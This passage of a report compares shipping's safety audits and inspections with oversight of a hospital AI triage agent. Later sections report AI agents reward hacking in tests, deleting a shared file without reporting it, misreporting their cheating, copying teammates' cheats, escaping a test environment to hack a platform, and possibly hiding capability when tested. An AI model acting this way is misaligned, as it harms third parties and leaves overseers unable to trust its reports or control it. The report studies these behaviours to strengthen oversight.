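That means 149 cases. At ten minutes each, they take about 25 hours to check, which is practical once or twice a year. For a breach that occurs in one case in 1,000, the same calculation gives 2,995 cases, which would take about 500 hours to check by hand. Finding rare faults therefore requires automatic searches of the logs or deliberate tests.

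The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. If the auditor notices only 70% of them, a true breach rate of 2% appears as 1.4%, and the necessary sample rises to 213.

An auditor who knows where breaches are likely can check far fewer cases. Suppose one case in ten arrives at night and all the breaches happen then. If 2% of all cases contain a breach, 20% of night cases do, and a random sample of 14 night cases has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the auditor may be wrong about the night shift, so part of the sample should still come from all hours.

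If an audit finds no breach in 60 random cases, the true breach rate could still plausibly be as high as 4.9%. The audit report should give that figure instead of stating that the department complies.

### Closing a finding

Suppose the auditor finds that six of 149 cases, or about 4%, have no recorded reason. The quick fix is an email reminding nurses to record their reasons. The auditor could mark the finding closed the same afternoon, with the email as evidence.

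But the nurses may have skipped the field because it is on a separate screen that takes 40 seconds to open. The corrective action is to move the field, and the hospital should check whether this worked before closing the finding. If the rate were still 4%, a new random sample of 74 cases would have less than a 5% chance of containing no breach, so finding none in a sample taken a month or two later would be reasonable evidence of improvement.

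Other findings need money or a decision from senior management. The chief executive could hold a management review every three months to look at findings that are still open or have recurred, and at updates that the hospital accepted, refused or rolled back. The hospital should assign each decision to a named person and set a date for it. It should then tell the nurses what it decided, as IMO's guidelines recommend for crews. Otherwise, the nurses will see only that someone came to check on them.

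### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

A hospital that doesn't want to design all this from scratch can start from ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. DNV's *Why the AI journey needs structured governance* describes it as the first AI management system standard that organisations can be certified against. The standard has the same basic structure as ISO 9001 and follows the "Plan-Do-Check-Act" cycle, in which an organisation plans its controls, applies them, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

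The standard requires internal audits, management reviews and corrective action, as the ISM Code does. It goes further than the Code by also requiring organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect people, control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. But it applies to organisations of every kind, so it can't specify how many stroke cases a hospital should retest or how quickly to roll back an update.

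No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001 have fewer AI incidents. DNV, which sells the certificates, says certification helps build trust. The closest evidence from shipping is the Greek survey, whose results favoured companies that had voluntarily obtained ISO 9001 certificates. A hospital can use ISO/IEC 42001 as a checklist for anything it has missed, and rely on its own retests and case samples to find out whether the agent is working safely.

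## Using outside auditors and inspectors

An organisation that audits itself can pick a lenient auditor, narrow the questions or ignore the answers. Shipping therefore adds outside checks. The flag State, or more often a recognized organization (RO) acting for it, audits each company and ship. Port inspectors board some visiting ships, and oil companies vet tankers before hiring them.

### How far certifiers differ

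The table shows how often five of the ROs in IMO's 2024 study found at least one non-conformity between 2019 and 2023. All five belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members are the best-known certifiers.

| RO | Company audits | With a non-conformity | Ship audits | With a non-conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,980 | 9.1% | 18,800 | 9.2% |
| B | 895 | 50.1% | 7,715 | 45.8% |
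| C | 3,585 | 19.2% | 14,641 | 22.5% |
| D | 2,617 | 21.4% | 8,090 | 20.3% |
| F | 5,063 | 26.1% | 21,696 | 24.2% |

B recorded non-conformities on ships five times as often as A, and with thousands of audits on each side, chance cannot explain the gap. A may have better clients or more lenient auditors, but part of the gap may also come from how the two ROs label their findings. The panel left out "observations", a milder kind of finding than non-conformities. An RO whose auditors write up small faults as observations would therefore look lenient in these figures even if it found just as many faults.

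One flag State supplied records of audits that eight recognized organizations (ROs) had carried out under its flag. Comparing those ROs would have been somewhat fairer, but the records did not identify them.

A shipping company told the panel that some of its ships and offices had passed flag State audits with no findings, and that port inspectors or an oil company then reported 20 findings within weeks. This is only one company's account, but a company has little reason to complain that its audits are too easy.

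### Faults that an audit might have caught

The panel chose 65 accident reports because they mentioned safety management. For each one, its analysts were asked whether an inspection before the accident could have revealed the fault in safety management. They answered "yes" for 37 reports and "maybe" or "probably" for 13, a total of 50 (77%).

Some of these judgements are convincing. On one ship, officers logged every day that they were using the bridge alarm, which sounds if the officer on watch stops responding. Investigators called the entries a "paper exercise". The key was left in the alarm, so anyone could switch it off, and an auditor could have found this by asking to see the key.

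Others doubt that outside audits catch unsafe habits. On one ship, the officer on watch did paperwork instead of keeping a lookout. An analyst thought an audit would have revealed this habit, but auditors often visit ships in port, where they cannot see how officers behave at sea.

The analysts also knew which fault had contributed to the accident, which an auditor who boards beforehand can't know. Suppose a ship has 300 things worth checking, and the auditor has time for 30, chosen at random. Any particular fault then has a 10% chance of being checked. After an accident, an analyst could truthfully say that an audit could have found the fault, even though nine out of ten competent audits would have missed it.

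The panel acknowledged that another analyst might have reached somewhat different conclusions. It used two analysts to reduce bias, but its annex lists the same single analyst for each of the first 30 reports.

A fairer test would give experienced auditors the documents that existed before each accident, mixed with documents from similar ships that had no accident. If the auditors could not tell which ships were in danger, better document audits would probably not have prevented many of these accidents.

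### Why audits may miss faults

Most of the groups that IMO's panel interviewed described problems with how ROs carry out audits. Some said that auditors spend too little time on board and may have to cover security and working conditions in the same visit. Most groups also objected to remote audits, which the COVID-19 pandemic had made temporarily necessary. A flag State official described owners who asked for a remote audit because their ship was in an impractical place and the RO had no surveyor there.

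Auditors don't have to watch an emergency drill unless the flag State requires it. An auditor who sees no drill learns that the crew has a procedure for launching the lifeboat, but not whether they can launch it.

Batalden and Sydnes (2015) interviewed 18 people in the industry about audits on offshore support vessels. They found that auditors judged compliance mainly from documents and that some lacked the operational knowledge to do more. Some companies had responded by adjusting their safety management systems to suit the audit instead of making them effective.

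Companies may also stage activity for the auditor, such as fictitious training. Herdzik (2026), in *Remarks on the Evaluation of the Correct Implementation of the ISM Code*, calls this fairly common and hard to detect. The article also mentions attempts to bribe inspectors, and owners who looked for a "friendlier" classification society. It gives no data on any of this and draws partly on conversations with ships' engineers, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

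Many interviewees blamed money. The owner pays the RO for the audit, and the same RO often surveys the ship's hull and machinery, so it could lose both contracts if its auditor is strict. A port State control official said that classification societies also quite often help develop the systems they later audit. One company said that flag States and ROs "almost don't want to tell us that we are not complying". Nearly all the groups thought that ROs were at risk of a conflict of interest.

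The five recognized organizations (ROs) that supplied data on major non-conformities recorded 1,649 of them in five years, about 5% of all their non-conformities. A flag State official had "yet to see an RO raising a major", but that can't be true of ROs in general.

### The certifiers' side

Half of the groups said that certification was effective and that audits were generally useful. A few said they had not experienced a conflict of interest. Recognized organizations (ROs) have surveyors around the world, and one large flag State said it could never cover its fleet without them. Letting one RO do all the work on a ship also helps, because someone who knows the ship's condition has a better idea of what its safety management should cover.

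The flag States said they supervise recognized organizations (ROs) by accepting only members of the International Association of Classification Societies, auditing them periodically, observing some of their audits and looking for trends in the results. They can also suspend an RO that performs badly. But an RO told the panel that this supervision varies "from annual visits to nothing at all", and the flag States reported that ships in their fleets had performed worse after they delegated certification.

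ROs also argue that no single RO can fix rushed audits, because if it spent an extra day on each ship, owners could switch to a cheaper one. Two ROs therefore wanted IMO to set guidelines on audit length. The argument is sound, although longer audits would also bring ROs higher fees.

The panel recommended that auditors work on board except in exceptional circumstances, observe drills and have a set time for each audit. It also wanted flag States to use one recognized organization (RO) for safety management and another for the ship's other certificates. One flag State has allowed this for 20 years and considers it effective, though it gave no figures. An RO could then audit safety management strictly without risking its contract for the ship's hull. But if owners still choose and pay the RO that audits their safety management, it has a reason to please them.

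### Inspectors in port

Port inspectors don't depend on shipowners for business, and they can detain a ship. At first glance, the Tokyo MoU records analysed by IMO's panel suggest that these inspectors have become much stricter about safety management.

| | 2013 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inspections | 31,018 | 22,732 | 24,894 | 30,887 |
| Inspections that found safety management deficiencies | 2,329 | 792 | 909 | 1,190 |
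| Detentions with such deficiencies | 577 | 212 | 329 | 447 |
| Detentions as a share of inspections with such deficiencies | 24.8% | 26.8% | 36.2% | 37.6% |
| The same detentions as a share of all inspections | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Inspectors detained between 23% and 27% of ships with safety management deficiencies each year until 2021, then the share jumped in a single year. A change in record-keeping may explain much of this. A code for deficiencies involving several parts of the ISM Code first appeared in the data in 2022, and inspectors used it 382 times that year and 449 times in 2023. The average number of safety management deficiencies recorded on each affected ship fell from 1.3 in 2013 to exactly one in 2023. If inspectors have also stopped recording minor faults, the detention rate could have risen without ships getting worse or inspectors getting stricter.

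A smaller share of inspections led to these detentions in 2023 than in 2013, although the share has risen since 2021. An AI regulator that publishes such figures should state when it changes its categories.

Port inspectors are also short of time. One told the panel that a ship may be due to sail in six hours with a tired crew, so inspectors often look at records without verifying that anyone did the work. This helps explain why inspections found far better compliance with rest rules than seafarers reported. Inspectors also struggle to confirm that a company has corrected its safety management. They can return to a detained ship and watch its repaired lifeboat engine start, but when the detention was over safety management, they receive a document saying that an outside audit has taken place.

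Inspectors who are independent of the owner can still be inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues (2020), whom the panel cites, analysed 125,259 inspections from the Tokyo MoU's database and found differences between member countries, which they attributed to the make-up of inspection teams and the inspectors' backgrounds. They still concluded that port State control improves safety. One company complained that former engineers concentrate on machinery and former captains on the bridge. One group reported that inspectors in some countries use their powers to demand bribes.

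### Oil companies as inspectors

Oil companies introduced Tanker Management and Self Assessment (TMSA), their own programme for the tankers they hire. According to the studies that IMO's panel reviewed, one reason was that the companies lacked confidence in ISM certificates. They thought the certified systems mostly reacted to problems and did too little to prevent them.

An oil company could lose its cargo and reputation in a spill, so it has strong reasons to be careful, and it can refuse to hire a tanker that doesn't satisfy it. A vetting organisation told the panel that it asks whether a ship has enough people for its actual work, regardless of the minimum the flag State approved. Port inspectors said they could do little more than compare the crew with that minimum.

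Almklov and Lamvik (2018), also cited by the panel, suggest that this kind of pressure has led some companies to exceed legal requirements. But parts of the industry whose customers care less face less scrutiny. Vetting can also produce paperwork for show, as it did on the Chinese tankers whose crews wrote harmless near-miss reports to satisfy inspectors.

Hospitals could use their position as customers in the same way. A provider may ignore one hospital's request for access to its test results, but would find it harder to ignore 40 hospitals that jointly refuse to renew their contracts until they get access.

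### An experiment on who pays

Shipping has no controlled test of whether auditors are more lenient when the client pays. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year field experiment there with 473 plants.

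About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians measured pollution again at a random selection of plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), when the true share was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This result matters most, because honest reports would be of little use if the plants kept polluting as much.

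The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central payment, the random assignment or the repeat measurements. A hospital that copied only one of them might see a smaller effect. Pollution is also easier to check than safety management, because a second technician can measure the same chimney, while two honest auditors may disagree about whether nurses are properly supervising an AI agent. But ROs and AI auditors also have a reason to report what a client wants if they depend on that client for their next job.

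### Who has to audit AI

Practices called AI audits often lack independent oversight, according to research that Davis and colleagues cite. Several new measures would require or encourage outside audits, but these measures are aimed at frontier developers.

| Measure | Who gets an outside audit | Force | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Law | Every year from 2028 |
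| White House Accord | Six companies | Voluntary | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Frontier developers | Proposal | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | No one: its duties for deployers include no outside audit | Law | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses |

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires independent audits, which the earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York do not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law and assess the internal controls it uses to do so (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor also needs technical expertise in AI safety. The audit report must describe any failure to comply (DLA Piper, 2026).

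Developers still hire and pay their auditors, as shipowners do with recognized organizations (ROs). To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the Illinois law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The audit fee is an exception but could not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law. These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a good report, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of getting next year's contract, which is the main worry about ROs.

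The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know all the standards those auditors may have to apply.

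*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its information security, its decisions about safety and its own use of its models. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception.

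Brundage and colleagues also propose rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could benefit from more auditing, but the Gujarat experiment supports the concern about how auditors are paid.

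None of these measures requires an outside audit of a hospital that uses a triage agent. If the agent counts as a medical device, European device law may require a private certifier to assess its manufacturer. That assessment does not cover how nurses use the agent in a given department, so the hospital would have to arrange an outside audit itself.

### Choices for a hospital

**Who selects and pays.** A regional health authority could collect a fixed fee from each hospital, keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them by lot. This copies the main features of the Gujarat experiment, though nobody appears to have tried it for AI. Without the list, the authority could assign an auditor who has never worked in an emergency department. If there is no such scheme, the hospital's board should choose the auditor, because the managers who bought the agent have a reason to want a favorable report.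 A single three-year contract that the hospital can't cancel over unwelcome findings would reduce the auditor's fear of losing the job. The auditor should not sell other services to the hospital or the agent's provider.

SB 315 gives auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A hospital can promise the same access to its own logs, incident reports and update tests, but it needs a contract clause to obtain the provider's records. If the provider is worried about trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on the provider's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

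Like an internal auditor, the outside auditor should visit the department as well as read its logs. The auditor should make at least one unannounced visit at night and watch a drill in which the department must work without the agent.

Under SB 315, the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit, within 30 days. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The hospital's AI oversight lead also needs the full report, because they have to follow up the findings. The auditor should write the public summary, since the hospital would be tempted to leave out the worst parts. Other hospitals using the same agent should be told immediately about any technical fault. One group told IMO's panel that ROs did not report the problems they found to flag States, which made it hard for anyone else to act on them.

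The report also needs an expiry date. A ship's certificate can last five years, but that would be too long for the triage agent, which changes several times a year. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. The hospital's report could list the version of the agent the auditor examined, and a major update would then require a new audit of whatever it affects.

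To check the auditors, a second team could repeat a random tenth of all audits without seeing the original reports. Brundage and colleagues want a national "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Flag States already have similar power over recognised organisations (ROs), but the differences in their supervision show that this power has little effect unless somebody regularly checks the ROs' work.

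### Telling a lenient auditor from a good client

When clients choose their auditors, a low rate of findings is ambiguous, as it is for organization A. Assigning auditors at random can remove much of this ambiguity. Suppose two groups of hospitals, North and South, use the same kind of agent. Two auditors each carry out 100 audits, 50 in North and 50 in South, assigned by lottery. The table shows the number of audits in which they find a serious breach.

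| | North (50 audits each) | South (50 audits each) | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Auditor B | 15 | 30 | 45 |

B finds five times as many breaches as A in both groups. Because the lottery assigned the auditors to hospitals, A could have had much better hospitals only by luck. If the two auditors were equally strict, the chance of a difference as large as 9 against 45 would be less than one in a million.

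Both auditors also find twice as many breaches in South as in North. North's total is 18 in 100 audits, compared with 36 for South, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so North is probably the better client.

Now suppose that North had always hired A and South had always hired B. At the same rates, A would record breaches in 6% of its audits of North, and B in 60% of its audits of South. This tenfold gap combines a fivefold difference between the auditors with a twofold difference between the hospitals, and nobody could separate the two from the records. The figures for real ROs have the same problem.

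If auditors are assigned by lottery and auditor B reports more serious breaches than auditor A, A may be missing breaches or B may be treating trivial matters as serious. Having a second team repeat some of each auditor's audits can help show which is happening. Suppose the team repeats 30 of A's audits, and A had found a serious breach in three of them. If the team finds serious breaches in 12, including those three, A missed serious breaches in nine audits. If the team finds them only in the same three, and also rejects most of B's findings when it repeats B's audits, B is too strict.

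Comparing two auditors over 100 audits each can reveal large differences in how often they find breaches, but not small ones. If one finds breaches in 20 of its 100 audits, the other would have to find them in about 33 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Collecting that many audits may also take too long. In a region with 20 hospitals, each audited once a year, two auditors splitting the work equally would need ten years to complete 100 audits each.

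A small region could instead give both auditors the same 40 patient records, ten of which contain a planted breach. If an auditor finds only four of the ten, the quality of the client can't explain the misses, because both auditors saw the same records. This tests only how well they read records, so someone should also accompany each auditor on a few night visits.

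## Where deployed AI differs from ships

Two hospitals that license the same triage agent keep using identical copies of it, whereas two bulk carriers from the same shipyard soon differ because they have different crews, cargoes and repairs. Such differences between AI and ships affect which of shipping's lessons a deployer can use unchanged.

### Many copies with the same fault

Ships can share a fault too. The crew of at least one other Synergy ship used a flushing pump to supply fuel to its generators, as the *Dali*'s crew did. But those ships were unlikely to lose power on the same night, whereas an AI provider can send a faulty update to every customer within minutes.

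Suppose 200 hospitals use the triage agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of a night on which the agent misranks every stroke patient. If these failures are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals have such a night in the same year is about 1 in 25,000. If the cause is always an update that all 200 receive, there is a 1% chance that all of them fail at once. Both cases average two bad nights a year across the 200 hospitals. But when the agent fails in the second case, ambulances can't take stroke patients to a hospital where it still works.

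Shared faults also make a good safety record less reassuring. A year without a serious accident on 200 independent ships provides 200 ship-years of evidence, but a year without a disaster at 200 hospitals using the same agent provides much less than 200 years of evidence about a fault in the model itself.

Two of shipping's lessons therefore become more important. One is to practise working without the system, because neighbouring hospitals may be unable to help. The other is to share near misses, since one nurse's report could protect patients in 199 other hospitals if the provider passes it on quickly. The hospitals could also agree to install updates on different days.

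IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) briefly covers shared failures. Under the code, designers should consider foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once, and protect against them mainly with independent layers of defence. The code also classifies an abnormal situation involving more than one ship as an alarm.

When one AI checks another, the check can easily lack independence. Suppose the triage agent misranks 2% of patients and a second AI catches 90% of those mistakes, so 0.2% of patients remain misranked. If both use the same model, the second may make the same mistakes and catch almost none. A hospital should find out which model each of its safeguards depends on.

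### Better records and fewer witnesses

Automatic logs make a deployer less dependent on staff reports than a shipping company is, which strengthens the case for auditing randomly chosen cases. The IMO's code for autonomous ships calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct a ship's operations, including automated decisions. Under the code, operators should keep these logs for at least 30 days and give them to accident investigators on request. A hospital using AI should keep its logs longer, because a patient who is harmed may not complain for months.

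Seafarers are better placed to report hazards than the people around a deployed AI system, because they live with those hazards. An officer who skips a lifeboat test may later need the lifeboat. A nurse who accepts a wrong ranking from software is in no danger, and the patient may never learn that the software influenced the wait. Personal danger isn't enough to make people speak up, since crews in the tanker studies hid accidents that could have hurt them, but those crews at least knew what had happened.

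Ships harm outsiders too, such as the six road workers on the Baltimore bridge. The objectives of IMO's *ISM Code* (2018) include preventing injuries and damage to property and the environment. But its reporting channels mostly serve people who work for the company.

With AI agents, the victims may have no connection to the deployer. Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026). In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

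Staff reports are therefore a weaker source of information about harm for AI than for ships. A hospital that uses an agent to rank patients has to look for harm itself, for instance by checking how the agent ranked those who came back within a week. A firm whose agent can send messages or log in to other systems should publish an address where people outside the firm can complain, and someone with the power to stop the agent has to read the complaints.

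### No inspector in port

Most AI deployments have no equivalent of port State control. A hospital inspector may check the emergency department's hygiene and staffing without asking about the triage agent.

This weakens the case for copying shipping's certificates on their own. Port inspectors sometimes find serious faults on ships whose papers are in order. Without these inspections, faults that a lenient auditor overlooked could stay hidden until an accident. A country that certified AI management but carried out no inspections would be adopting only part of shipping's system.

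Existing inspectors could fill some of the gap. An inspector visiting an emergency department could ask a nurse to switch to manual triage and watch what happens. AI is also easier to inspect than a ship in one respect, because a regulator could send the same 500 test cases to every hospital's agent in an afternoon. But this would work only if the agent handled test cases the same way it handles real patients.

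### Agents that cut corners

AI agents sometimes exploit a flaw in how their work is checked instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of test runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The table shows some of the results. Those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are as reported by InternetUA.

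| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Similarly, a hospital agent that has to shorten the waiting list could cancel appointments that patients still need without reporting it.

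The rate of cheating depends heavily on the model, even among models from one developer. If the triage agent's provider switched from one Google model in the table to another, the rate could rise almost eightfold. However, the rates in the table don't show how often an agent would cheat in an emergency department.

The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in earlier tests, which ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The cheating rates included 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. An agent's own account therefore cannot replace an independent log.

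Users also report misbehaviour outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as involving destructive actions and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour because the number of tasks agents completed is unknown.

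### How cheating spreads between agents

Many organisations now use several agents that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads among them. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

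When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record showing what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents also began cheating without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

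Rejecting cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents could also carry cheating over to a new task. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%.

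Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

The models also differed in how they responded to an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. The experiments show that cheating can spread, but they don't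 measure how often it spreads in a hospital.

### Why managing human error is not enough

A safety management system mainly helps people who intend to do their job properly but may be tired, badly trained, hurried or afraid. It therefore relies on rest, training, clear procedures, drills and protection for people who admit mistakes. Vaid's agents had clear instructions and the skill to follow them, but many still wrote code designed to get past the check. If another check of the same kind were added, they might just try to get past that one too.

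Seafarers cheat deliberately too, for instance by falsifying their records of rest hours, so shipping's warnings against judging work by its paperwork also apply to AI agents. Shipping's remedies are less likely to work for AI. A shipping company can remove the bonus that tempts a crew to hide an accident, or stop punishing honest reports, but a deployer usually can't change how the developer trained the model. Correcting one copy of the model in a conversation also doesn't correct the others.

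Seafarers valued circulars about accidents on other ships, but an AI agent that reads about a teammate's cheat may copy it. The hospital should therefore tell its staff about the cheat but keep it out of the records that other agents read. Warnings can still help. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated even after a warning. The most reliable response is probably to fix the faulty check and limit what the agent can do without a person's approval.

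Agents may also behave differently under test. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes AI that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. A model that can detect that it is being tested may show less harmful capability than it has, or conceal that its aims differ from its developer's. A ship's crew also behaves better when an auditor is on board, but the auditor can talk to the crew and look for signs of past neglect.

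Planted errors and invented patients are less useful if the agent can recognise them, although they still help find ordinary faults. The hospital should make invented cases look like real ones and compare the results with a sample of real cases. Suppose the agent skips a required step in 3 of 300 invented cases and in 18 of 300 real ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The gap would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the agent recognised the invented cases, because they may be easier.

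### What shipping does about automation

Shipping has started to adapt its safety management to automation. In May 2026, IMO adopted a voluntary code for cargo ships that operate themselves and those that people control from a remote operations centre ashore.

The master stays responsible for the ship and may work from the remote centre, but must be on board if anyone else is on board. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time, and each needs enough time and information to understand the situation before taking command. The override for automated navigation should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls.

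The company must extend its safety management system to the remote centre and document how it divides tasks between ship, centre and office. Audits of the company also cover the centre's work. If a separate firm runs the centre, it can set up its own system and obtain certificates similar to those under the ISM Code. A centre approved to control one ship may need a new review before it takes on a second.

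da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. A nurse with more rankings to check than time allows is in the same position.

The code supports extending safety management to automated systems, but there is little evidence yet that this works. At the meeting that adopted the code, one delegation said there was too little experience with remote centres to decide whether to treat them as part of a ship's bridge, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). IMO plans a trial phase to gain that experience and aims to bring a mandatory code into force in 2032. Several delegations called that date unrealistic and suggested 2036.

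IMO could adopt the mandatory code before the trial phase is complete, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026). That would repeat a mistake from the 1990s, when governments made the ISM Code binding without planning how to measure its effect. Da Luz wants the trial phase to examine failed overrides, poor connections and near misses instead of just counting safe voyages.

The code is also a limited guide to AI agents that cheat. Its eight software principles include reliability, accountability and controllability, but none specifically addresses software that games the checks on it. The code calls for software to have a clearly defined range of conditions in which it can work safely. A general-purpose model has no natural range, so the hospital has to set one, for example by allowing the agent to rank adults but not children.

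### Whether older industries are a good guide

Researchers often look to older industries for ways to govern AI. Davis and colleagues drew on aviation for their work on audits, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. The best argument for this is that older industries have already tried many of the available institutions, and their failures killed people. A hospital can learn from the *El Faro* that naming a designated person doesn't guarantee support for those in danger.

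According to Hatz, critics say AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison to hold. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, develops quickly and unpredictably, and depends heavily on private companies. A rule that worked for nuclear weapons may therefore fail for AI, and a familiar comparison can make the rule seem safer than it is.

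Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful even when the fields differ. It can supply concepts, show which past failures to avoid and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also instructive. For instance, Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues, based partly on nuclear arms races, in which spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging faster deployment of immature systems. Similarly, a hospital might give its agent more work after the agent passes an audit.

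This is a good defence of studying other industries, but it doesn't justify copying their rules. An analogy can hardly fail if it counts as useful whether or not its lesson transfers. A deployer should turn each lesson into something it can check. For example, experience in shipping suggests that reviewers without enough time will approve work they have not read, and a hospital using AI can test that with its own logs.

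Another objection is that process standards reward the appearance of safety. The best evidence comes from shipping, including rest records that looked far better than what seafarers reported. On this view, a certificate can be worse than no certificate, because it takes time away from real precautions and reassures people who would otherwise stay alert. Vaid's results strengthen the objection for AI, since agents cheated more when they learned what the system would accept.

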